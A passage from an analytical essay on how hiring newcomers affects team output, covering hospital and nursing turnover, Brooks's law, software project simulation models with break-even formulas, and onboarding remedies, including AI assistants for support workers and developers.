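When new graduates arrive in July, a hospital also loses its most experienced residents, and the remaining ones start jobs they have never done. The July results therefore don't isolate the effect of newcomers. Output would fall even if the new graduates needed no help. Young and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News (2011), found little evidence on how much of the decline came from inexperience, poor supervision or the loss of people who knew the hospital's systems.

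The results also don't isolate the effect of congestion. To do that, researchers would have to compare hospitals that admit all their residents in July with similar ones that spread the same number over the year. Huckman and Barro mention law and consulting firms, which also start most of their recruits together but lose experienced staff gradually. These firms would provide a cleaner test of mass arrivals if researchers could measure their output as well as a hospital's.

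The closest evidence on congestion comes from differences in supervision. Huckman and Barro compared major teaching hospitals by their number of attending physicians, the fully trained doctors who oversee residents, per resident. In July, the death rate barely changed at the fifth of hospitals with the most attending physicians per resident, but rose by about 0.15 percentage points at the others. The difference is only weakly significant, and it loses significance once they allow for a hospital's reputation, which may attract better residents. The average stay rose in both groups. More supervisors may therefore prevent the worst mistakes without lowering the cost of the changeover.

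The hospitals that relied most heavily on residents also had no clear rise in deaths. If only the number of newcomers mattered, these hospitals should have done worst. They may have planned for July more carefully because they had more to lose, though Huckman and Barro couldn't rule out that these hospitals had more able residents.

### Nurses who join established teams

Nurses arrive and leave throughout the year, which makes it easier to separate the effects of arrivals from those of departures. Bartel, Beaulieu and colleagues (2014), in *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment*, linked 907,993 patients to the nurses on 151 hospital units run by the US Veterans Administration from late 2002 to 2006. Three registered nurses typically looked after about 16 patients on a shift. Bartel and colleagues compared months within the same unit and year, so lasting differences between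 units in managers, equipment or patients don't affect the result. They measured productivity by how much longer or shorter patients stayed than expected from their diagnoses and other characteristics.

Patients stayed longer when an experienced nurse left and also when a new one joined. Both effects were in addition to those expected from the change in the nurses' average skill and experience. This is evidence that an arrival disrupts a team even when nobody leaves. Nurses share tasks and pass information between shifts, so a newcomer who doesn't know the routines can slow down her colleagues as well as her own patients' care.

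Fierce Healthcare reports that patients' stays were 1.3% shorter for each additional year of nurses' average tenure on the unit, while Bartel and colleagues found no significant benefit from years spent elsewhere in the hospital. In a hypothetical unit of ten nurses, replacing one who has been there ten years with a newcomer would lower average tenure by a year and lengthen stays by about 1.3%, not counting any extra disruption. Temporary agency nurses, who get little or no orientation, added working hours but did not improve patients' outcomes.

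The nursing results don't separate the productivity lost to a newcomer's own slowness from the productivity lost when colleagues spend time helping. They also estimate the effect of staffing changes in general, so they don't show whether three nurses who join a unit together reduce productivity more than three who join months apart.

### Turnover in shops

Because staff at the Chinese menswear stores described earlier had to give notice, Kuhn and Yu could separate how daily sales changed after a worker announced a departure, after the worker left, and after the replacement arrived. In the version they published in 2021, they identify four costs of turnover: working short-staffed, onboarding the replacement, incumbents' time spent recruiting, and lower morale after a colleague gives notice.

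The departure causes short-staffing and lower morale, so a team that is only growing would avoid both, but it would still have to recruit and onboard people. The onboarding cost includes the newcomer's low sales and any time colleagues spend helping. As with the nurses, the totals don't show how much each contributes.

Kuhn and Yu estimate that the overall cost of turnover was modest, with 10% higher turnover costing the company about as much as a 0.6% pay rise. They credit the company's personnel policies. In an earlier working paper, they report that only a quarter of departures left a store short-staffed under these policies. If costs rose in proportion to turnover, doubling turnover would cost about as much as a 6% pay rise. With congestion it would cost more, because more stores would have to train several people at once, and their remaining staff would have less experience to pass on.

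## When adding people lowers a team's output

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large programming project at IBM, wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He admitted that this was an "outrageous oversimplification", but according to McConnell, he still considered it the best rough approximation to the truth twenty years later.

Brooks's law concerns projects that are already late, though people often cite it as an argument against fast hiring in general. A newcomer lowers a team's total output only while teammates lose more work by helping than the newcomer adds. In three well-known models of growing software teams, newcomers add more from the first day than their training takes away. Output falls in those models only when the modelers add other burdens, such as communication or on-call duty.

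### Why a bigger team can be slower

Brooks gave three reasons. Training newcomers takes time from the people who would otherwise be finishing the project. A bigger team also has more to coordinate, because the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other grows much faster than the team. Four people form six pairs, while ten form 45. Finally, some work can't be split. If a test takes three weeks to run, a second tester won't get the result any sooner.

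Training takes the team's time only until the newcomer has learned the job, whereas the extra communication continues as long as the team stays large. Work that can't be split lowers output only indirectly, by leaving the newcomer with nothing useful to do, so the team never recovers the time it spent on training.

### The basic condition

Suppose a team has S incumbents who each produce one unit of work a month, and J newcomers who each produce p units. Each newcomer has a mentoring load of m, and the supervisor weight is w. The team's output is then

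output = S + J(p − wm)

A newcomer lowers a team's output only while wm is greater than p, where p is the newcomer's productivity as a share of a full worker's, m is the share of an incumbent's time the newcomer uses, and w is the value of that time relative to other workers' time. If a team of four, each producing one unit, adds a newcomer who works at 30% of full productivity and uses 20% of an incumbent's time, output rises to 4.1 units when w is 1 and falls to 3.9 when w is 2. Output stays at 4 when w is 1.5, the weight Bishop assumed for supervisors in the American employer surveys.

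In this formula, the speed of hiring affects how much output changes but never whether it rises or falls. Four newcomers at the same stage change output by four times as much as one does, and doubling every month's intake in a year-long hiring plan doubles each month's gain or loss. The pattern of hiring can still matter, because a team that hires more people each month than the month before always has many who have just started. Its output can therefore stay low for longer than it would with steady hiring.

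Any limit on the speed of hiring must therefore come from something the formula leaves out. One possible source is congestion, such as the mild decline in newcomers' success that Bloesch and Weber estimated on GitHub. Another is a cap on mentoring time. For example, if only one incumbent can teach and she can spare half her week, but each newcomer needs 40% of her week, the first newcomer gets enough help and the second gets a quarter of what they need. The second newcomer then takes longer to learn, or the incumbent neglects work that only she can do. A third is a deadline, because a newcomer who would eventually add more output than their training took away may not have time to do so.

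### The break-even point

The condition describes a single moment. To find the break-even point, one has to add up gains and losses from the start date. Suppose p rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the ramp-up time T, while m falls in a straight line from m₀ to 0. After t months, the newcomer's net contribution per month is

t/T − wm₀(1 − t/T)

This is negative until t reaches wm₀T/(1 + wm₀). Summed from the start date, the newcomer's total contribution is

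(1 + wm₀)t²/(2T) − wm₀t

If wm₀ is at most 1, the total returns to zero at

**break-even point = 2wm₀T/(1 + wm₀)**

Counting from the start date, the newcomer takes exactly twice as long to make up for the lost output as to stop lowering monthly output. The monthly contribution rises in a straight line, so the later gains take as long to offset the earlier losses as those losses took to build up.

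If wm₀ is greater than 1, the team is still behind when the newcomer reaches full productivity, by (wm₀ − 1)T/2 months of work. From then on the newcomer needs no help and adds a month's work every month, so

**break-even point = T(1 + wm₀)/2**

In the first case, a newcomer has a six-month ramp-up and starts by using 40% of the time of a mentor whose work is worth 1.5 times a typical hire's, so wm₀ is 0.6. The newcomer lowers the team's output for the first two and a quarter months. By then the team has lost about 13 or 14 days of work, and it breaks even after four and a half months.

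In the second case, ramp-up also takes six months, but the newcomer starts by using half the time of a specialist whose work is worth three times a typical hire's, so wm₀ is 1.5. Over the six months, the newcomer produces three months' worth of work, and the specialist loses a month and a half of working time, worth four and a half months of a typical hire's work. The team is therefore a month and a half behind when the newcomer becomes fully productive, and it breaks even seven and a half months after the hire.

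Survey guesses suggest that ordinary skilled jobs are closer to the first case. The Swiss employers described earlier estimated that colleagues' teaching took the equivalent of 26% of one skilled worker's time over 3.75 months. If that load fell linearly to zero, it started at 52%. This figure roughly includes the supervisor weight, because the survey valued teaching in money. The formula then gives a break-even point of about two and a half months.

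In both formulas, the break-even point is proportional to T. A team that expects a four-month ramp-up and gets an eight-month one will take twice as long as planned to make up its lost output, even if the mentoring load starts at the same level.

### What the formula implies for deadlines

A newcomer can help a team meet a deadline only if the deadline falls after the break-even point and the team can divide the remaining work. If the newcomer in the first case joins four incumbents who are on course to finish in three months, the newcomer reduces the team's output by 0.6 months' worth of work over that period, and the team finishes about three working days late. If the same team had six months of work left, the newcomer would add 1.2 months' worth, and the team would finish about five days early. Brooks's law therefore holds for this newcomer only in the three-month case, and the effect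 is small in both.

In the second case, six months isn't enough. The team would be a month and a half of work behind at the deadline and would finish about six days late.

Shape of Code derives a simpler condition by treating training as a separate period in which the newcomer produces nothing. The time left after training must be longer than the total effort spent on training divided by what the newcomer then produces per day. If incumbents spend 15 days on training and the newcomer then does three-quarters of a day's work per day, the project needs more than 20 working days after training to more than make up for that effort.

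The blogger could find no data on training effort in software projects and doubted that a log of every conversation with a newcomer would capture all of that effort. When an incumbent stops to teach, other people may be waiting for that incumbent's work. The blogger suggests that with many newcomers at once, these small delays could bring a project to a halt.

### The Abdel-Hamid and Madnick model

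Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick built the best-known simulation of these effects and described it in *Software Project Dynamics* (1991). Han (1997) rebuilt it in newer software and listed its equations in *Using System Dynamics in Business Simulation Training Games*. In the model, a newcomer takes an average of 80 working days to become experienced. Until then, the newcomer works half as fast as an incumbent and uses 20% of one incumbent's time.

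With those numbers and a supervisor weight of 1, each newcomer adds about 0.3 of an incumbent's output from the first day, so training slows the growth of the project's output but can't make output fall.

Adding people can lower a team's output because communication losses grow with team size. In the model, communication and weaker motivation reduce output by 1.5% in a team of five, 6% in a team of ten, 24% in a team of 20 and 54% in a team of 30. Combined with the training figures, these losses mean that a newcomer immediately raises the output of a team of up to 14 experienced people but lowers that of a larger team. One newcomer raises the output of a team of five by about 5% and lowers that of a team of 20 by about 2%. Once trained, additional people continue to raise total output until the team has about 24 members.

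Those percentages exclude mistakes. In the model, a team of only newcomers makes twice as many errors per task as an experienced team, and someone has to fix them later. A newcomer can therefore help the team finish tasks faster while adding to the work that remains.

The 80 days and the 20% are assumed inputs. Abdel-Hamid (1990) explains in *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* that the model rests on a field study of project managers in five organizations. *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, which extends the model, adds that the model's developers supplemented the interviews with published findings. The inputs therefore reflect managers' experience and earlier research, and should not be quoted as measurements of ramp-up. Still, the 80 days is within the range Zhou and Mockus measured for routine work on smaller projects, and the 20% is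 close to American employers' estimates.

Researchers change these inputs to suit their purposes. In *An Experimental Investigation of Time Delays in Software Project Staffing*, Bosley (1994) had graduate students play project managers. Some managed newcomers who took 80 days to assimilate, and others managed newcomers who took nine days.

The model also treats learning crudely. *Dynamics of Agile Software Development* points out that a newcomer's productivity in the model stays at half the experienced level until the day they count as experienced. The paper replaces this jump with a learning curve based on the team's average experience. It assumes that new hires bring 0.2 years of experience, against 1.5 for the original staff, which implies that a team of only new hires would work at about 52% of the original team's speed. That is almost the same starting level as in the older model, but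 productivity then rises gradually.

### How well the model fits real projects

Abdel-Hamid tested the model on software that NASA developed for a satellite. NASA expected the project to require 16,000 program instructions, 1,100 person-days and 320 working days. The project ended up requiring 24,400 instructions, 2,200 person-days and 380 working days. The simulation closely matched the project's changing schedule, cost and staffing, including a burst of hiring near the end.

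That burst of hiring is unusual, because managers in the model normally become more cautious about hiring as the deadline approaches. They compare the time left with the 120 days it takes to recruit and assimilate someone. In Han's version, they hire everyone the schedule calls for when at least 180 days remain, give the schedule's demands a 40% weight at 108 days, and stop hiring at 36 days. NASA had tied the software to a launch date and couldn't let it slip, so its managers hired anyway.

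Stephan (1992), in *The Use of Statistical Measures to Validate System Dynamics Models*, compared the simulation with data from this project and a second one, and concluded that the results supported confidence in the model. But Stephan also quotes the developers as saying they built it to give a general understanding of how projects behave, rather than to predict exact values. A simulation with more than 100 causal links can match a project's total cost even if some inputs are wrong, because an overestimate of training time can offset an underestimate of rework.

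Abdel-Hamid and Madnick concluded from their model that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but, contrary to Brooks's law, doesn't always make it finish later. Brooks deferred to their work in the 1995 edition of his book. In separate simulations, Abdel-Hamid found that different rates of turnover, hiring and assimilation could raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%. That range includes the effects of people leaving, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of newcomers alone.

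In a 1999 simulation study by Hsia, Hsu and Kung, adding people always raised a project's cost but delayed the project only when enough of the tasks had to follow one another. If the remaining work is a single chain of tasks, a newcomer takes up a mentor's time and can't shorten the chain.

A later NASA simulation also links more staff with earlier completion. In *Software-Engineering Process Simulation Model (SEPS)*, Lin, Abdel-Hamid and Sherif (1992) simulated a hypothetical project of 128,000 lines of code whose team would have grown to 25 people without a staffing limit. Lowering the limit toward ten people lengthened the project and saved little total effort. Starting with ten people instead of two reduced both time and effort. These runs varied team size rather than the timing of late additions, so they are more relevant to fast hiring than to Brooks's law.

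Lin and colleagues tested their model on a completed NASA project, and its staffing predictions were off by about 1.8 people. They had first adjusted about 20 inputs to that project's circumstances, so the close match is weak evidence that any one of those inputs is correct.

### Madachy's model

Raymond Madachy, a software engineering researcher, built a much simpler model of Brooks's law that teachers still use in class. It assumes that a newcomer takes 20 working days to become experienced and uses a quarter of an incumbent's time until then. It also assumes that newcomers work at 0.8 times a nominal rate and experienced staff at 1.2 times, so a newcomer starts out two-thirds as productive as an experienced colleague. The 20-day figure is far shorter than the ramp-up times researchers have measured for developers.

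McGill University's *Forrester System Dynamics Modelling of Software Development Processes*, a student exercise, applies these inputs to a project with three experienced programmers. Students work out what happens if the manager adds two or five programmers after 100 days. Each newcomer contributes 0.8 of the nominal rate but reduces the rest of the team's output by 0.3 (a quarter of an experienced programmer's 1.2), for a net gain of 0.5. Without communication losses, adding five programmers would raise output by about 70% on the day they arrived.

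The exercise then reduces each person's output by a percentage equal to the square of the team's size. Each person loses 9% on a team of three, 25% on a team of five and 64% on a team of eight. The assignment gives Brooks's law as the expected result, and any loss students find comes entirely from the communication term.

A team of three programmers would finish the project after about 509 days. Adding two more raises output by 5% immediately and by 37% once the newcomers have learned the job, and the project ends after about 402 days. Adding five cuts output by a third at first and eventually raises it only 5% above its original level. The team needs about 140 days to recover the early loss but still finishes after about 495 days, 14 working days earlier than with no new staff. If the manager had added the five programmers with 100 days of work left, the project would have finished late.

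A sixth newcomer would lower output permanently, and a team of ten would produce nothing. The exercise describes its own way of modeling communication as naive. The assumed losses differ widely among the models, as the table shows.

| Model | Loss with 5 people | Loss with 10 people | Loss with 20 people | Team size with the highest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdel-Hamid and Madnick | 1.5% | 6% | 24% | About 24 |
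| Lin and colleagues | 7% | 16% | 31% | 50 |
| McGill University | 25% | 100% | Formula breaks down | 6 |

Lin and colleagues based their curve on interviews and published research, and Abdel-Hamid and Madnick built their whole model from the same kinds of sources. Yet one curve implies that a team should stop growing at 24 people, and the other at 50. For a team of five or six, both curves imply that communication reduces output only slightly, while the classroom formula implies a serious loss.

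### Three engineers who do the work of one

Will Larson joined Uber when its staff was doubling every six months. In *Productivity in the age of hypergrowth*, Larson calculates that if engineers need six to twelve months to get up to speed, a company growing that fast can end up with two untrained engineers for every trained one.

Larson assumes that an untrained engineer does a third as much as a trained one, and that the trained engineer loses half the week to training. The three of them together then produce 1.16 times the output of one trained engineer. (Larson puts training at ten hours a week for each trained engineer, but the total works only if it takes ten hours for each newcomer.)

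The calculation then adds the time spent hiring. If about one candidate in ten joins, a company that wants to double in size has to conduct ten interviews for every engineer it already has, at two hours each. New engineers can't interview anyone for their first six months, so the trained ones spend three to four hours a week interviewing. This lowers the trained engineer's output from 0.5 to 0.4 and the total to 1.06.

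Finally, trained engineers take turns being on call to fix faults in the live system. Larson assumes each is on call one week a month and spends half of that week on this work, which averages five hours a week. That leaves the trained engineer with 0.275 of a normal week, and the three people together produce about 0.94 of what one trained engineer normally would.

The first two totals are low for a team of three, but both are higher than what the trained engineer would have produced alone, so the newcomers lowered output per person while slightly raising total output. The last total falls below one only because Larson counts on-call duty for the larger team but not for the smaller one, which Larson admits is unfair. With the same duty, the engineer working alone would have produced 0.875, slightly less than the team of three.

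Larson calls the calculation "handwavy math" and the ratio of two newcomers to one incumbent close to a worst case. The calculation may be most useful for showing how little spare time the incumbent has. A third newcomer would need another ten hours a week, and the trained engineer has only eleven left. A team that reaches this limit on mentoring time can't add people without losing more output per hire than before.

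The next table compares the three models' training assumptions. The last column gives p divided by m, the supervisor weight above which a newcomer would lower output at first.

| Model | Newcomer's productivity (p) | Mentoring load (m) | Net effect of one newcomer if w = 1 | Output falls if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdel-Hamid and Madnick | 0.50 | 20% | +0.30 | 2.5 |
| Madachy | 0.67 | 25% | +0.42 | 2.7 |
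| Larson | 0.33 | 25% | +0.08 | 1.3 |

All three models assume that the newcomer starts with substantial productivity, and their results depend heavily on that assumption. In the Chinese menswear stores, by contrast, replacements added little in their first week. In the break-even formulas, a newcomer who starts at zero productivity lowers output at first, whatever the supervisor weight. The three models also leave out this weight, which matters most in a team that depends on one or two experts.

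### McConnell's objection

McConnell used to repeat Brooks's law to other managers but came to think it wrong for most projects. New people can help a team early on, but at some point adding them starts to do harm. The law therefore holds only in a project's final phase, and managers are bad at knowing when that phase has begun.

Many teams believe their project is 90% complete throughout the second half of its duration. A team that has just missed its release date may announce a three-week delay and refuse new staff because three weeks is too short to train anyone. Six months later, it is still working and wishes it had hired them. Given the six months that remained, the team should have hired the newcomer from the first break-even example, though refusing would have been right if the three-week estimate had been accurate.

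McConnell also doubts that training takes as much time as Brooks supposed. In Brooks's example, three people work for two months, and two more then join and need a month of training each. McConnell finds this absurd, because three people can't do enough in two months to take anyone a month to learn. Even if training did take a month, and one incumbent taught both newcomers full-time, the team would lose one person-month of work, which the newcomers would make up within two weeks of finishing their training. Training alone would then delay only a project due within about six weeks of their arrival.

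The objection is weaker for research and other specialized work. McConnell expects well-run projects to have good documentation and designs that divide the work into separate parts, so that newcomers need less teaching. A small team still working out what to build may have neither. McConnell's claim that training takes far too little effort for the law to hold is also based on experience, without measurements of the time incumbents lose.

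McConnell accepts that every project reaches a point where adding staff is counterproductive, so his essay is not the "definitive refutation" of the law that an article in Communications of the ACM (2019) calls it. The disagreement is about how early that point comes. In the 1970s, Gordon and Lamb similarly recommended that managers of a slipping project add people early and add more than seem necessary. The output formula supports this advice if most of the new people will break even before the deadline; otherwise, each extra person lengthens the delay.

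### Has anyone tested the law?

A direct test would compare late projects that added people with similar late projects that didn't. Plenty of cases exist. McConnell cites a British study in which about half the managers of projects more than 30% over schedule or budget had tried adding staff. But managers probably add people to the projects in the worst trouble, so a simple comparison would make new staff look harmful even if they helped.

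In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote and colleagues compared teams of different sizes across a very large set of GitHub projects. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), which revisits the study, reports that developers in larger teams each produced less on several measures. Gote and colleagues concluded that Brooks's law applies to collaborative software development.

The study supports the Ringelmann effect, a finding from psychology that individuals contribute less as their group grows. This is a weaker claim than that adding people lowers a team's output, since total output can rise while output per person falls. The study also compares team sizes in general, without isolating people who joined late projects.

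Researchers disagree about whether output per person falls as open-source teams grow. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) defends the finding that total output can grow faster than the number of contributors. The two sides disagree partly about which projects to count, since one studied large, popular projects and the other drew a random sample. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study in which output grew faster than team size, but the advantage began to shrink once a team had more than ten members. Successful projects also attract contributors, so a large team may be a result of high output as well as a cause of it.

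Commercial data are less favorable to large teams. QSM, which sells project-estimation software, found in its database that projects with large teams didn't take notably longer than average. On small projects, large teams finished in the industry average time or less, but this advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. The large teams' software had more defects and cost about three times the average for a system of 50,000 lines and almost eight times the average for one of a million.

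If cost mostly reflects the number of people, these companies paid for several times as much labor and got a similar amount of software in about the same time. That is a much worse return than most of the simulations predict for teams of moderate size. However, QSM suspects that some of the companies were already in serious trouble when they decided to use so many people. Its comparison can't separate the cost of a large team from the cost of whatever had gone wrong.

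## What shortens ramp-up or saves incumbents' time

A team can reduce the productivity it loses to onboarding by shortening ramp-up time (T), lowering the mentoring load (m), or having fewer newcomers at once. Many remedies improve one of these but worsen another.

The straight-line model used earlier for the break-even point can also compare remedies. Over the whole ramp-up, the newcomer falls short of a full worker's output by T/2 months of work, and the mentor's lost time is worth wm₀T/2, where m₀ is the mentoring load on the first day. So

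**total cost = T(1 + wm₀)/2**

The newcomer in the earlier example has a six-month ramp-up and starts by using 40% of the time of a mentor whose work is worth 1.5 times a typical hire's. The total loss is 4.8 months of a typical hire's work, 3 from the newcomer's shortfall and 1.8 from the mentor's. Cutting ramp-up by a quarter saves 1.2 months, while cutting the mentoring load by a quarter saves only 0.45. Doubling the mentoring load reduces the total loss only if it brings ramp-up below about 4.4 months, and halving it does so as long as ramp-up stays under about 7.4 months.

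| Remedy | Main effect | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned mentor | Shorter T, higher m | The mentor |
| Chosen starter tasks | Shorter T | Whoever finds and explains the tasks |
| Group course | Lower m if several people attend | The instructor, sometimes outside the team |
| Documentation | Lower m | The incumbents who write and update it |
| Hiring former interns | Slightly shorter T | The interns' mentors, before the hire |
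| Recent hires as mentors | Lower w | The recent hires, who have less time to learn |
| Spaced start dates | Fewer newcomers at once | The team, which waits longer for some hires |
| AI assistant | Faster early output, fewer questions | Reviewers, and perhaps the newcomer's own learning |

### Mentors and starter tasks

In 2013 Facebook ran a program in which experienced developers mentored about 120 students joining open-source projects. The students met their mentors at a three-day event in California and then worked from their own universities, while the mentors helped them find tasks, explained the software and reviewed their code. *The Role of Mentoring and Project Characteristics for Onboarding* (Fagerholm, Guinea and colleagues, 2014) compared the students on four projects with a random sample of developers who had joined the same projects on their own.

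Over 16 weeks, the mentored students made 98 commits (changes saved to the project's code) and the comparison group made 42. The paper describes the difference as about threefold, but the ratio calculated from its totals is between 2.2 and 2.4 on each project.

Even that ratio probably overstates the benefit of mentoring. The students were working for university courses, which gave them a reason to continue that casual volunteers lack. Fagerholm and colleagues also excluded each project's most active developers from the comparison, some of whom may once have been newcomers who did very well without a mentor. They call the mentors' time a significant investment but didn't measure it, so we can't tell from the study whether mentoring reduced the total productivity lost to onboarding or shifted the loss to the mentors.

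Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, picked out easy first bugs for newcomers and mentored their early contributions. Labuschagne and Holmes (2015), in *Do Onboarding Programs Work?*, found that developers who joined through these programs were half as likely to become long-term members as those who joined without them.

The programs may not have caused people to leave. Confident, committed developers may not bother with an onboarding program, so those who use one may have been likelier to leave from the start. The two studies also measure different things, and a mentor could easily raise a newcomer's output for 16 weeks without making that person want to stay. But retention determines what mentors get back for their time. If each newcomer takes ten hours of help, mentors spend 50 hours for each lasting member when one in five stays, and 100 hours when one in ten does.

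Mentors can burn out. As an example, *Newcomers’ Barriers. . . Is That All?* (2018) quotes a project that told its mailing list it would skip that year's Google Summer of Code, a mentoring program for new contributors. Fagerholm and colleagues suggest limiting the length of mentorships and giving newcomers work that would otherwise be neglected, so that the mentor gets something in return.

Among paid staff in the pooled surveys described earlier, more mentoring was associated with only slightly better performance. Assigning a mentor is still a sensible default, because somebody has to answer the newcomer's questions and an assignment at least makes the time this takes visible. The case for intensive mentoring is weaker, and it gets weaker the more valuable the mentor's own work is.

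Starter tasks take less time to set up, since finding one takes a few minutes. In Microsoft's experiment with trivial first changes, pull requests rose 23%. If even part of that rise was real output, it was worth many times the minutes spent finding the task.

Larger starter tasks bring less benefit for the time incumbents spend on them. An incumbent who could fix a small bug in half an hour may spend two hours explaining it and reviewing the newcomer's attempt, so the task is worthwhile only for what the newcomer learns. Facebook's mentors began with small tasks and then let students choose harder ones. Open-source projects often just label starter tasks "good first issues", and some use machine learning to identify them. *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?* (2023) notes that nobody had established whether newcomers also need an expert's help with these tasks.

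### Courses and documentation

A course lets one instructor teach many newcomers at once. Suppose an incumbent spends 30 hours preparing a course that takes ten hours to teach and replaces ten hours of individual help for each person who attends. With four newcomers in one session, the course takes as much of the incumbent's time as teaching them one by one. With eight, it saves 40 hours. A team that hires two people a year and teaches them together needs three years to recover the preparation time. If the two start months apart and each take the course alone, the team never recovers that time.

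The saving also depends on whether the course replaces individual help. In the meta-analyses summarized earlier, group training away from experienced staff was the tactic most weakly associated with good outcomes. A course is best suited to knowledge that every newcomer needs and that rarely changes, such as how to use the company's standard tools.

Someone outside the team can sometimes do the teaching. *Open Source Software Onboarding as a University Course* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to teach students, as part of their degree, how to join open-source projects. A course like this moves some of the teaching from a project's incumbents to a university, which can teach a whole class at once. It can't cover everything about a particular project, so the project's members still have to help.

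Documentation doesn't require a minimum group size, since one newcomer can read it this year and another the next. Missing documentation was the clearest obstacle to a first change in Microsoft's survey, which is good evidence of a problem but doesn't show how many weeks better documents would save. Incumbents must spend time writing the documents before anyone benefits, and more time updating them whenever the system changes. An outdated document can take up more time than it saves, because the newcomer follows it, gets stuck and then interrupts someone anyway.

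One newer format is the code tour, which leads a reader through a program and explains each step. *LACY* (2026) describes a system in which experts curate tours with help from AI, to give newcomers some of what a mentor would tell them. The paper's review of earlier work found no published test of how well code tours work in company onboarding.

### Former interns, recent hires and start dates

Hiring a former intern moves some of the onboarding to before the start date. At Microsoft, former interns ramped up 5–10% faster than other new hires. In the six-month example, that saves a quarter to half a month. If a three-month internship took 20% of the same mentor's time, that came to 0.9 months, about two to four times the later saving. The internship is worth it only if the intern's own work was useful or the team learned whom to hire. Learning whom to hire may be the larger benefit, since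 a single bad hire can waste a whole ramp-up.

Using recent hires as mentors mainly reduces w, the value of each hour of the mentor's time. Suppose a senior specialist can answer a question in one hour and a recent hire needs an hour and a half. If the specialist's time is worth three times the recent hire's, the recent hire's answer costs half as much. Respondents to Microsoft's survey credited recent hires with doing the most to shorten ramp-up, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. Recent hires may also pass on misunderstandings, and teaching takes time they could spend on harder work. They are probably better suited to answering questions about tools and procedures than questions about design.

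Spacing start dates lowers the peak load on mentors. If two newcomers each need 40% of the same mentor's time at first, and that share falls steadily to zero over six months, starting them together takes up 80% of her time at the peak. Starting the second three months later lowers the peak to 60%, and waiting six months lowers it to 40%. The total hours of help are the same in all three cases, unless newcomers learn more slowly when they share the mentor's time.

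If the second hire starts three months later, the team gets three months' less work from that person by any later date. The delay is worthwhile when the mentor would otherwise run out of time, like the trained engineer in Larson's calculation, or when congestion is severe. The mild congestion that Bloesch and Weber found on GitHub would justify a short gap at most. Spacing out hires also conflicts with group courses, which are most efficient when everyone starts together.

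### AI assistants in customer support

The clearest evidence that AI can help new hires ramp up faster comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers who got access to an AI chat assistant at different times. The assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced workers. Workers with two months of experience who used the assistant performed as well as workers with more than six months of experience who didn't have it.

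That is a large gain, but it doesn't mean that T fell by two-thirds, because neither two months nor six is when a newcomer matched a typical incumbent. The most experienced workers became only slightly faster with the assistant, and the quality of their conversations fell a little, so newcomers also closed part of the gap with incumbents who had the same tool.

A later randomized trial found a similar pattern, though the tool helped less with solving customers' problems. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant to some support workers at the Chinese company Alibaba. It suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Workers who had it identified problems faster, finished chats sooner and received better ratings, but their customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before.

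The weakest workers gained the most. Among the fifth of workers with the best earlier ratings, the tool lowered ratings and increased repeat requests. These workers were handling several chats at once. With the tool, they turned away from each chat for longer and replied more slowly, so Ni and colleagues suggest that it disrupted their routines. The trial measured the speed and quality of chats, not how long newcomers took to reach full productivity.

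Support work suits this kind of help unusually well because many customers have the same few problems and a worker can quickly see whether a suggestion fits. A new software developer more often faces a problem specific to one system.

### AI assistants for new developers

The most optimistic figures on developers come from DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' productivity. Engineering Enablement's *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* (2026), an issue of DX's newsletter, reports that in a sample of 400 companies, developers who used AI every day took an average of 39 days from their start date to their tenth merged pull request in late 2025 and 33 days by April 2026. An earlier analysis found that in some companies, developers took 91 days to reach the tenth merged pull request without AI and 49 with daily use.

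These developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. People who use it daily may be more experienced or more eager, and companies that encourage it may also have better documentation. The two averages describe different groups of hires, so the six-day improvement could partly reflect changes in who was hired or who counted as a daily user. An average of completed times can also leave out people who haven't yet reached their tenth change, which would make the latest hires look faster than they are.

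A tenth pull request also doesn't mark full productivity, since all ten changes may be spelling corrections. AI speeds up incumbents as well. If newcomers and incumbents both make changes 50% faster, newcomers reach their tenth change sooner but remain proportionally just as far behind. Engineering Enablement itself calls the measure narrow and says it doesn't capture the quality of the changes, the rework they cause or how well new hires understand the system.

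Microsoft's AI onboarding tool, FirstMate, led to faster first pull requests, which may be closer to a real saving of time. According to Houck and colleagues, the tool worked by automating computer setup, document search and the introduction to the code. Few people would miss spending a week on permissions and settings, but setting up a computer was part of what made a trivial first change useful to new hires. Automating it may remove some of the learning along with the delay, and Houck and colleagues don't report how FirstMate's users did over the following year.

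Junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they now turned first to AI with questions they had once taken to documentation, forums or more experienced colleagues. This should lower m. Most also said they learned less deeply by asking AI than by reading and trial and error.

Newcomers may also benefit less from AI tools than incumbents. *LACY* cites a study in which experienced contributors using AI gave expert-level insights 70% of the time, compared with 48% for less experienced ones. Someone who knows the code can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. The pattern is reversed in customer support, and the difference may depend on how much of the necessary knowledge is already built into the tool.

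### Does AI help reduce learning?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a programming library that none of them had used before. They gave a randomly chosen half a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more. On average, the AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions to the AI. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

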